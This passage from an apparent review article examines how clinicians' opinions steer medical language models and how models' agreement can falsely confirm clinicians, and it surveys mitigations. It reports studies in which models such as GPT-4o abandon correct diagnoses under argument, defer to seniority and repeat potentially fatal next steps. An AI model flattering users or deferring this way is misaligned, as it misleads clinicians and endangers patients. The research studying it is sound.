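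Researchers have measured how much a clinician's opinion changes the model's answer, but they know much less about whether the changed answer then makes the same clinician more certain.

### How a clinician's list changes the model's list

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 61 Case Records from the New England Journal of Medicine, detailed accounts of difficult real cases. The models ran in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before it answered. Each configuration produced a differential diagnosis and a list of next steps 20 times from the case description alone, and 20 times with each of two versions of a clinician's opinion attached. The model's instructions were to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

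The expert version of the opinion came from the journal's published discussion and included the correct diagnosis. For the misleading version, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced clinician might propose. This version didn't argue for any particular wrong diagnosis.

Lopez and colleagues measured what they call content steering, in which a model takes up a clinician's diagnoses or plans and presents them as its own analysis. They count only the overlap between the model's answer and the clinician's that exceeds the overlap when the model works alone. Content steering is harder to notice than open agreement because a steered differential looks like any other, whereas readers can tell that the clinician's idea has influenced a reply that begins by praising it.

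With the expert opinion attached, the share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The model's list included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, a significant increase in all 21 configurations. With the misleading opinion, the list included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average, with large differences between models.

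| Model | Change in how often the list included the correct diagnosis, with misleading input (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3 80B, without extended reasoning | −11.7 |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | −10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all settings | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Qwen3 80B, with extended reasoning | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, both settings | −0.7 and +0.2 |

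The gain from expert input is less useful than its size suggests. The expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve its score by copying from the list, and Lopez and colleagues couldn't distinguish copying from better reasoning. A clinician who has already thought of the correct diagnosis also learns little when a model repeats it. The model's ranking may still help them, because the models put the correct diagnosis first more often after expert input.

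The loss is smaller, but it affects the clinicians who most need a second opinion because they have missed the diagnosis. GPT-5 without extended reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of its answers when it worked alone and in 65.1% after it received a list that omitted the diagnosis. Incomplete lists seem to have affected some models much as GPT-4's ranked lists affected the radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues.

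The published cases may have been in the models' training data. That would probably have helped the models keep the correct diagnosis, so the misleading input could do more damage with new patients.

Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o answers that physicians had submitted in the trial by Everett and colleagues. The share of GPT-4o's answers with at least three diagnoses in common with the physician's rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. This suggests that physicians in the trial who asked for a second opinion received one that contained many of their own ideas, although the trial used GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o. Misleading input was also common, as 25 of the 92 answers in the dataset lacked both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it.

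### Repeating a harmful plan

Content steering also affected the plans models proposed. Clinicians used a World Health Organization scale to grade 246 of the misleading next steps by the worst harm each could cause. The researchers then counted how often the models repeated these steps.

| Potential harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs, average of all models | Repeated in more than half of the runs, average of all models | Repeated at least once by GPT-4o | Repeated at least once by Gemini 3 Pro (high reasoning) |
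|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 87.9% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 90.2% | 31.1% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Most models repeated dangerous steps less often than mild ones, but GPT-4o repeated both at nearly the same rate. The percentages in the last row are imprecise, since they imply that only 27 steps fell into that category.

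The "at least one run" columns overstate how many harmful steps a clinician who asks once would see. They also include steps that the model might have proposed without prompting from the clinician. The share of the harmful steps that the average answer contained shows the effect of the clinician's input more clearly. It rose by 34.2 percentage points for GPT-4o and by no more than about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro.

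A bad plan can also keep the resident and the model reinforcing each other's view of the diagnosis. If the resident's plan leaves out blood cultures and the model returns it unchanged, there will be no culture result that could count against the diagnosis.

### Accepting correction and resisting error

Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician argue with the models. They took conversations in which the correct diagnosis was on the model's list and asked the model to choose one diagnosis. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The table covers arguments that came with supporting reasons.

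| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3 80B, without extended reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 26.3% to 27.5% | 5.6% to 7.3% |
| Qwen3 80B, with extended reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

These figures correspond to the correct adoption and correct resistance rates, except that the model now receives the advice. The two rates add up to 103% for GPT-4o, close to the 100% that blind deference would give. They add up to 141% for GPT-5 without extended reasoning and about 120% for GPT-5 at its highest setting. More reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but much harder to correct, and by this measure worse at telling good arguments from bad. The comparison is rough, because the cases a model first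 gets wrong are probably harder than those it gets right.

GPT-4o often changed its diagnosis in response to a weak argument, switching in 78.5% of cases to one that only an inexperienced clinician would have considered. The effect of giving reasons varied between models. GPT-5 without extended reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one, and in 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched less often when the clinician gave reasons (42.9%) than when they didn't (73.9%). A clinician who knows how one model responds to a challenge therefore can't assume that another will respond the same way.

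### Seniority and the trainee who is right

The clinician's rank also affects the model's answers. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 308 exam-style questions, each with five options. They added a sentence saying which option a clinician had chosen, and changed only the clinician's role between versions of each question.

| Clinician's stated role | Clinician wrong: model gave the same wrong answer (GPT-4o / Qwen3.7-plus / Claude Sonnet 5) | Clinician right: change in the model's accuracy, in points (same order) |
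|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 5.9% / 6.6% / 5.6% | −3.2 / +0.6 / −4.2 |
| Resident | 6.9% / 8.3% / 5.7% | −2.6 / +2.6 / +2.3 |
| Attending (fully qualified) | 9.1% / 10.1% / 7.6% | +1.9 / +5.8 / +4.9 |
| Specialist in the field | 16.7% / 9.9% / 14.9% | +10.1 / +5.2 / +8.8 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a specialist's wrong answer more than twice as often as a student's. They also did slightly worse than usual when a student gave them the right answer, but that drop was only 10 to 13 questions out of 308 and could be due to chance. The gap between the student and the specialist was about 13 points for both models and is less likely to be due to chance.

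This is a problem when a trainee is right and the consultant is wrong. Suppose the resident suspects a heart valve infection, the consultant favours Still's disease, and the resident asks a model to check the consultant's view. If the model agrees with the consultant, the resident may feel outvoted by two independent judges, although the model may partly be copying the consultant. Zhu and colleagues didn't test direct disagreement between clinicians of different rank, but their results suggest that naming the consultant's rank would make the problem worse.

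Trainees can overcome much of this by giving reasons. When GPT-4o started with a wrong answer, it switched to the right one 58.0% of the time if a student gave that answer with a valid explanation, but only 36.4% of the time if a specialist gave it without an explanation.

Reasons also make wrong answers more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a plausible case for each wrong option, then presented it to the model as a clinician's view. These fabricated views overturned 31.2% of GPT-4o's correct decisions, or 38.7% when the message also claimed professional authority. A wrong answer with neither reasons nor authority overturned 1.2%. The figure of about 30% comes from one older model answering exam questions and responding to arguments it had written itself. Arguments from real clinicians could be more or less persuasive.

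Newer models can still give in to social pressure. When models were told that three physicians unanimously disagreed with their correct answer, but were given no alternative, GPT-4o abandoned the answer in 9.7% of cases, Qwen3.7-plus in 28.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.8%. When they were also told that a clinical guideline supported their answer, the rate fell below 1% for all three, although none of them checked the guideline. A claim of seniority doesn't always add pressure. Over ten rounds of disagreement, GPT-4o gave up a correct answer at some point in 22.7% of cases when the user simply disagreed, and in 8.3% when the user claimed to be a senior physician.

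GPT-4o was far easier to mislead in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, where it switched to the wrong diagnosis 97% of the time, than in those by Zhu and colleagues. Several differences could explain this. The journal cases are open-ended and hard, whereas an exam question usually contains a clue that settles the answer. Lopez and colleagues chose wrong diagnoses that experts had found difficult to dismiss, while Zhu and colleagues averaged over all four wrong options. One study also told the model it was the clinician's collaborator, while the other told it to diagnose correctly from the evidence. Neither study shows which of these differences matters most, so a single figure for how easily GPT-4o changes its answer would be misleading.

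Patients can influence models too. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) used a simulated patient to describe 1,273 exam cases to six older models over three rounds of conversation. When the patient held to a wrong self-diagnosis and stressed the symptoms that fitted it, the models' accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%. No real patients took part, and the researchers deliberately made the simulated patient's bias strong. The result still suggests that the loop may start before the clinician has a hunch, because the hunch may come from a patient who has already discussed it with a chatbot.

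### How much a model's agreement is worth

Agreement is evidence only if the model agrees more often when the clinician is right than when the clinician is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

updated belief = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

In this formula, p is the clinician's belief that their diagnosis is right, a is the chance that the model agrees if the diagnosis is right, and b is the chance that the model agrees if the diagnosis is wrong.

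Suppose a clinician is 40% sure of a diagnosis and argues for it until GPT-4o agrees. Using the rates measured by Lopez and colleagues:

(0.4 × 1.00) ÷ (0.4 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.97) = 41%

The agreement should hardly change the clinician's mind. An adviser who agreed with 80% of right diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones would provide much better evidence:

(0.4 × 0.80) ÷ (0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.20) = 73%

A clinician who mistakes GPT-4o for that adviser will feel 73% sure when only 41% is justified, and the 32-point difference is false confirmation.

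The rates of 100% and 97% come only from cases in which the model first disagreed with the clinician. The calculation therefore applies to agreement that the clinician won by arguing, and its starting figure of 40% has to be the clinician's belief after seeing the model disagree. That disagreement may have been the most informative part of the conversation. If the clinician's belief was instead 40% before the disagreement, and a model working alone picks the clinician's diagnosis 80% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, the disagreement should lower that belief to 14%. Persuading the model to agree, at GPT-4o's rates, should then raise it only to 15%. A clinician who remembers only the final agreement could end the same conversation at 73%.

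Models that switch less readily give more informative agreement.

| Model or adviser | Agrees after argument if the clinician is right | Agrees after argument if the clinician is wrong | What a 40% belief should become |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 41% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% | 56% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 26% | 6% | 74% |
| Invented adviser | 80% | 20% | 73% |

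At its highest setting, GPT-5 rarely switches to the clinician's answer, so a switch is about as strong evidence for that answer as the invented adviser's agreement. But it also does not switch in about three-quarters of the cases in which the clinician is right. A failure to switch is therefore only weak evidence against the clinician, and should lower a 40% belief that the clinician is right to about 34%.

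On exam questions, at least, a hunch mentioned in passing does less damage than an argument. Zhu and colleagues' results imply that GPT-4o gave the same answer as a specialist 81.5% of the time when the specialist was right and 16.7% when the specialist was wrong. If a specialist is 40% confident in an answer, the model's agreement should raise that confidence to about 76%. For a medical student, the rates were 68.2% and 5.9%, so the same 40% should rise to about 89%. A student can learn more from the model's agreement than a specialist can because the model follows students less. The 76% and 89% figures are probably too high for real patients, because Zhu and colleagues gave every wrong option equal weight. Clinicians tend to make the mistakes that look most plausible, and a model may be prone to the same mistakes.

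The clinician can avoid this mutual influence by recording a diagnosis before consulting the model and leaving it out of the prompt. If the model then gives the same diagnosis, the agreement is better evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

### When the exchange continues

False confirmation can grow over a conversation. If the clinician who starts at 40% treats three agreements as independent opinions from the 80/20 adviser, their belief rises to 73%, then 91%, then 98%. At GPT-4o's rates, three independent agreements would justify a belief of only about 42%. Even that is too high, because the second and third replies largely repeat the first.

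Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly well. They consider a person who starts with some facts (d₀), states a hypothesis, and receives a new piece of evidence (d₁) from a chatbot. If the chatbot draws the evidence from the real world, repeated exchanges bring the person closer to the truth. If it instead generates evidence that would be expected were the stated hypothesis true, then on average, for every hypothesis h:

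expected value of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The average is taken over the hypotheses that people might state and the evidence they would then receive. For example, 100 residents might see the same patient, with 40 suggesting Still's disease and 60 an infection. Each then consults a model that supplies points in favour of their suggestion. Afterwards about 40 still favour Still's disease and 60 an infection, so the group is no nearer the truth, but each resident becomes surer as the exchanges continue. The points may all be accurate. The residents' only mistake is assuming that the model selected the points without regard to their suggestion.

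Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 members of the public with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two.

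| How GPT-5.1 chose the next sequence | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group), but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

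This experiment comes close to a complete loop, because each person's guess could shape the next sequence, and that sequence could shape their next guess. But it differs greatly from clinical practice. The puzzle had low stakes, took about five minutes, and used a rule that makes confirming examples especially uninformative. Doctors know more about disease than participants knew about the rule, and a test result can contradict both the doctor and the model if someone orders the right test.

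### A feedback loop outside medicine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In the main one, 50 participants briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition system on these judgements, and it amplified this small bias, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time.

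A new group of 50 people then did the task with the system's help. On every trial they answered first, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. Before using the system, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they were using it, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" drifted from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They were learning the system's bias as well as deferring to its answers. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such drift.

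Part of the difference came from how the answers were labelled. When the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, participants changed their minds in 31.8% of disagreements, compared with 11.3% when they knew the answers were human. In another experiment, people estimated the direction of moving dots with help from accurate and biased algorithms. The accurate algorithm improved their own judgements and the biased one distorted them by a similar amount, but participants thought the biased one had influenced them less.

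For clinicians, such a loop could continue from one patient to the next. A doctor who has absorbed a model's preference for certain diagnoses would start the next conversation already leaning towards them, and the model could then appear to confirm the doctor's hunches. Answering before the model does wouldn't prevent this, because people's first answers drifted in the face experiment.

The evidence on how clinicians and models influence each other is indirect. Glickman and Sharot used different people at each stage of their experiments, so no participant received an amplified version of their own bias. Their system amplified bias through training on noisy human judgements, whereas content steering happens within a conversation and needs no retraining. The experiments included no clinicians, the tasks were simple, and the systems gave answers without arguments.

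### The experiment that would close the gap

A literature search found no study that follows real clinicians through several exchanges with a model and records how both the clinician's and the model's opinions change. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how the model's behaviour affects clinicians' decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians in the second-opinion group had one exchange, in which they submitted their answers and then received an analysis that the model made after seeing them. No physicians in the trial submitted answers and then received an analysis made without them, so the trial can't show whether the answers' influence on the model helped or hurt.

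Parts of a suitable design already exist. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), physicians listed up to ten diagnoses for a case unaided, then revised their lists with either ordinary search tools or a language model. The group with search tools shows how much physicians improve just by looking again. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tracks how a model's diagnoses change during a conversation. The model gives its five leading diagnoses, with its confidence in each, at the start and after each of three messages in which a simulated patient presses a belief. A closed-loop experiment could replace the simulated patient with a real clinician and record both the clinician's and the model's diagnoses and confidence at each of these points.

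Each case would begin with a referral letter that suggests a diagnosis, chosen at random to be either correct or plausible but wrong. The researchers could then vary the clinicians' starting hunch instead of waiting for them to make mistakes. Clinicians would list their diagnoses with a probability for each, then work in one of three randomly assigned groups.

| Group | What the model receives | What the group contributes |
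|---|---|---|
| Opinion shared | The case and everything the clinician writes | The full loop |
| Opinion withheld | The case and the clinician's factual questions, with opinions removed by software | The same model's advice without steering |
| No model | Nothing | The effect of thinking again |

Clinicians in the first two groups would use the same screen and wouldn't know whether the model had received their opinion. The model would also answer every case alone in the background, so the researchers could identify the diagnoses it took from the clinician. After the last exchange, the researchers would have clinicians diagnose a few new patients without help, to test whether any bias had carried over.

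If the loop exists, clinicians who start with a wrong letter should become more confident in the wrong diagnosis when the model is given their opinion than when it isn't, and the gap should widen with each exchange. If their confidence rises equally in both groups, clinicians may be discounting agreement they prompted, and steering would be less dangerous than the model studies suggest. The cases with a correct letter would show how much is lost by withholding the opinion, since a model may give more useful advice when it is given a good hunch.

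Such a trial would have to be larger than most of those described so far. Suppose clinicians recover from a wrong letter in 50% of cases when the model doesn't know their opinion and in 40% when it does. If every answer were independent, researchers would need about 385 cases with a wrong letter in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each clinician answered six cases, three of them with a wrong letter, each group would need about 155 clinicians, with a modest allowance for the similarity of one person's answers. A difference of 20 points, such as 60% against 40%, would need only about 40 clinicians per group.

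## What reduces the effect of wrong advice?

A good remedy makes clinicians reject more wrong advice without making them reject more right advice. Telling them to distrust the model makes them reject more of both. In the opening section's example, only the doctor was right in 10 cases and only the model was right in 25, so a doctor who ignored the model would be right in those 10 cases but wrong in the 25. Developers, hospitals, teachers and regulators have proposed ways to make clinicians more selective, but researchers have tested few of these on clinicians.

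### A warning beside the advice

The Lahore team that ran the trial with planted errors has also tested a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes. Each vignette came with a prepared recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could open or ignore. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

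One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two warnings whenever they opened a recommendation. The first warning gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard sets of medical questions, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was specific to the case and showed a percentage with a red, orange or green light.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings made no difference in the three cases with sound advice, they raised scores by about 15 points in the cases with faulty advice. Under the same assumption, the shortfall in the first Lahore trial was about 28 points per case with faulty advice, so the warnings may have made up roughly half of it. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and the second had no group that received only sound advice.

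According to the trial's registration, the researchers planned to have three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) rate their confidence in the recommendation, and to set the light's colour from the average. Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical questions, orange means that it is above that figure but below 100%, and green means that all three ratings are 100%.

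Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and two of the raters are fully confident. The light turns red if the third rater's confidence, r, is low enough:

(100 + 100 + r) ÷ 3 < 90, so r < 70

One doubtful rater can therefore trigger the warning. The standard for green is so strict that much sound advice probably gets an orange light, and the useful distinction for the physician is between red and orange.

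The trial can't show which warning worked, because everyone in the second group saw both the accuracy figure and the light. The accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can only make physicians more or less trusting in general, whereas the light can make them doubt one recommendation and accept the next. This difference matters outside the trial because general caution helps when half of the advice is wrong, but would mostly lead physicians to reject good advice from a tool that is wrong in one case in 20. To separate the effects, researchers would need two more groups, one for each warning.

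### When the raters make the same mistake

The light helps only if the rating models detect the error. Suppose each of the three models would approve 20% of wrong recommendations. If their errors are independent, all three will approve 0.8% of wrong recommendations (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always make errors on the same cases, all three will approve 20%, and the second and third models add nothing.

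Models can agree on a wrong answer. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model, answer each of a set of medical exam questions eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Eight answers from one small model will share more mistakes than answers from three large models made by different companies, so these rates don't apply to the traffic light. But models trained on much the same text can learn the same misconception. A physician would then see a wrong diagnosis with an orange or green light beside it, which is probably worse than no light.

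Tests with planted errors may understate this problem. GPT-5.1 was rating a mistake that the researchers had inserted into its text. In a clinic it would be rating its own mistake, and whatever led it to recommend a wrong diagnosis may also lead it to report high confidence in that diagnosis.

The proportion of wrong advice also affects how often a red light is justified. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. When half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 80% of red lights are justified. When 5% are wrong, 100 recommendations produce 4 justified red lights and 19 false alarms, so about one in six is justified. Physicians who meet that many false alarms may stop looking at the light, and a trial with six cases is too short to show this.

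### Training and a first answer

Hospitals can try to change what clinicians do, for example through training, instead of what they see. In the first Lahore trial, however, physicians with 20 hours of training were still less accurate when the advice contained planted errors. Training may do more to help physicians use good advice. Cusacovich and colleagues note that other studies suggest larger benefits from language models when physicians also receive AI training.

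Lopez and colleagues recommend teaching clinicians how the model they use responds to disagreement. Clinicians would learn to get the model's answer before offering their own opinion if it changes its answer easily, and to treat its answer as a separate second opinion rather than argue with it if it rarely does. This training goes out of date whenever the hospital changes the model or its reasoning setting.

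Software can also require clinicians to enter a diagnosis before it shows them the model's, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that check software for security flaws, cites earlier research in which cognitive forcing reduced people's over-reliance on AI. The benefit is less certain for clinicians, because the trials that varied which diagnosis came first did not report how well physicians resisted wrong advice, and family doctors who received a list of diagnoses late mostly did not use it.

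Clinicians also dislike the extra work. Hansen and Lind, in *When Experts and Students Disagree*, summarise a study by Bach and colleagues in which clinicians tried several such measures in a simulated workflow. Making their own diagnosis first encouraged clinicians to think independently but made them less efficient. Some found written justifications redundant. Prompts to reconsider when they disagreed with the AI helped them find things they had overlooked, but risked making the AI seem like an authoritative fact-checker.

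A reminder to think first is easier to add than a requirement, but users can ignore it. Hansen and Lind built a chatbot for predicting recovery after a stroke and tested it on ten students with no medical training and three neurologists. One version told users to review the patient's data before asking for a prediction, and the other added a prompt to consider alternatives. Six of the ten students noticed no difference between the two versions, and six said they had formed no view of the patient before the chatbot gave its own. The neurologists found the reminder to review the data pointless because they already did so. They liked the prompt to consider alternatives, but none of them changed an answer. The study was tiny and did not measure accuracy, but it suggests that an instruction to think first has little effect on the users who most need it unless the software enforces it.

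Clinicians can be required to write down a first answer and still get an independent one from the model, as long as they keep theirs out of the prompt. The drawbacks are some typing and the loss of any improvement a good hunch might have made to the model's answer.

### Telling physicians who is responsible

Clinicians might check advice more carefully if they knew they would be held responsible for the result. Liu and Wu tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), an online experiment run between December 2025 and January 2026. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group.

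Every physician read ten vignettes adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult. For each one, they gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, they could revise their own. The groups differed only in the messages they saw about responsibility. One group read that physicians were fully responsible, and another that physicians shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. A third ("dynamic") group saw reminders of responsibility when the physician and the model disagreed. The control group saw no such messages.

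| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control (points, 95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility had no detectable effect, perhaps because most already assume they do. Reminders at the moment of disagreement were associated with a large gain.

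That gain is hard to interpret as resistance to wrong advice, because Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was wrong. The dynamic and equal-responsibility groups both agreed with the model and revised their answers more than the other groups did, and they didn't differ significantly from each other on these measures. Yet their final accuracy differed by 22 points, or about two cases in ten. Accepting more good advice doesn't easily explain this gap, even if the model was right on nearly all of these exam questions, because the equal-responsibility group should then have improved too. If the advice was the same for everyone, either the dynamic group must have been far better at choosing when to revise, or chance must have played a part in groups of 24.

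Liu and Wu define the confidence gap as the absolute difference between a physician's confidence and whether the diagnosis was correct. If they calculated it for each answer, the dynamic group's gap of 0.04 would mean that its physicians had almost no confidence in the 28% of answers they got wrong, which seems unlikely. The figure more likely compares average confidence with average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether physicians knew which of their answers to doubt.

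A reminder triggered by disagreement also fails to appear when the physician and the model make the same mistake. In this experiment, the software then moved straight on to the next case. Liu and Wu add that physicians might stop noticing the reminders over time. They specified their analysis before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards, and the physicians knew which messages they were getting. Repeating the experiment while controlling how often the model is wrong would make the result much easier to trust.

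### Changing what the model receives and returns

Other safeguards act on the model rather than the clinician. The simplest is to tell the model that the clinician may be wrong. Lopez and colleagues tested three prompts that do this on GPT-5 without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The first added a statement of uncertainty to the clinician's opinion, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning". The second told the model that the user was inexperienced, and the third combined the two messages.

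A misleading list of diagnoses made GPT-5 include the correct one 10.4 points less often, and all three prompts closed that gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 70.5% to 67.3% with the misleading list, but reached 73.0% with the statement of uncertainty. The prompts improved the ranking less, and with misleading input GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still put the correct diagnosis first about as rarely as they had without the prompts. None of the prompts reduced the large benefit of an expert's opinion.

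The prompts also made the models less likely to repeat a clinician's harmful next steps. The table averages the results over the three models and three prompts.

| Potential harm | Repeated in more than half of 20 runs: before | After | Repeated in at least one run: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 23.2% | 2.8% | 53.1% | 20.7% |
| Moderate | 24.2% | 1.2% | 53.5% | 19.0% |
| Severe | 7.7% | 0.5% | 31.1% | 23.5% |
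| Death | 3.7% | 2.9% | 29.6% | 23.5% |

The prompts helped least with the most dangerous steps, and GPT-5 was the main exception to the improvement. Without the prompts, it repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once. With them, it repeated between 37.0% and 51.9%, depending on the prompt. There were only 27 such steps, so the change ranged from one fewer repeated step to three more.

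Adding a sentence of doubt takes almost no effort, and the software could do it automatically. However, this study tested only how the sentence affects the model's answers, and nobody read those answers and made a decision. The sentence also does nothing about mistakes that the model makes on its own.

The other safeguard is to run the model many times and keep only the recommendations that recur. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs, the share of potentially fatal steps that the average model repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. It fell to zero for ten of the 21 model configurations, but GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% and Llama 3.3 70B repeated 33.3%. This method also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps that an expert had suggested, and it requires 20 times as much computation as a single answer.

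The fall from 32.1% overstates the benefit to a clinician who would otherwise have asked once, so a fairer comparison is between one answer and the filtered answer. If the runs are independent, the chance that a step survives the filter depends on how often the model proposes it:

| Chance that the step appears in a single answer | Chance that it survives the filter |
|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% |
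| 30% | 2% |
| 60% | 76% |
| 80% | more than 99% |

The filter removes almost all occasional errors but makes frequent errors more likely to reach the clinician. It also removes good ideas that the model produces only occasionally. If a model suggests blood cultures for the resident's patient in only three runs out of ten, the filter will nearly always remove that suggestion.

Wang and colleagues tried to catch errors that a model makes consistently. When all eight sampled answers to a question agreed, they searched for evidence against that answer and asked the model again. Wrong answers changed more often than right ones (14.0% to 26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% to 5.5%), but most wrong answers stayed the same. Wang and colleagues then combined this test with a measure of whether the eight sets of reasons supported one another, and had the system withhold its least secure answers.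 The share of answers that were wrong fell from 13.4% to 9.0%, but the system left unanswered about 45% of the questions on which the samples had agreed.

### Questions from a supervisor

A senior clinician reviews trainees' decisions, a safeguard that most qualified doctors lack. In 2025, Abdulnour and colleagues advised supervisors to include the trainee's use of AI in that review. The supervisor asks how the trainee reasoned about the case and how they used the model, then what evidence supports the model's answer. The supervisor then gives feedback, teaches, and advises the trainee on how to use the model next time.

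The questions for the resident with the feverish patient would be simple. What did you think before you asked the model? What did you type? What else could raise the ferritin? The last question would lead the resident to consider infection and notice the missing blood cultures, and repeating the model's case for Still's disease wouldn't answer it.

Abdulnour and colleagues offered this as a teaching method and did not test it in a trial. The nearest evidence is a year-long study by Xin and colleagues, in which students who used diagnostic AI under supervision reported better critical thinking, but it had no unsupervised group. A proper test would compare trainees whose supervisors ask these questions with trainees whose supervisors review cases as usual, and then give both groups wrong advice while they work unsupervised.

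Supervision also depends on a supervisor being available. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners interviewed in Germany said that limited access to colleagues made language models more useful, but also made them more likely to accept a suggestion without enough checking. Most insisted that the decision remained theirs, but three described a case in which the output had come close to influencing them strongly. A supervisor who hears about a case the next morning can still correct the trainee's reasoning, but that may be too late to help the patient.

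### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stay aware of this bias. The duty does not apply yet, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A developer might try to satisfy it with a warning or a training module, but the first Lahore trial suggests that awareness alone is a weak standard.

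American rules rely more on the clinician's ability to check the software's advice. The law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. One of the four conditions is that the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

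The guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces, recommends that developers provide four kinds of information to meet this condition:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, and of what quality
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated it, including the data and the results of clinical studies
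- relevant facts about the individual patient, including what is missing or unexpected

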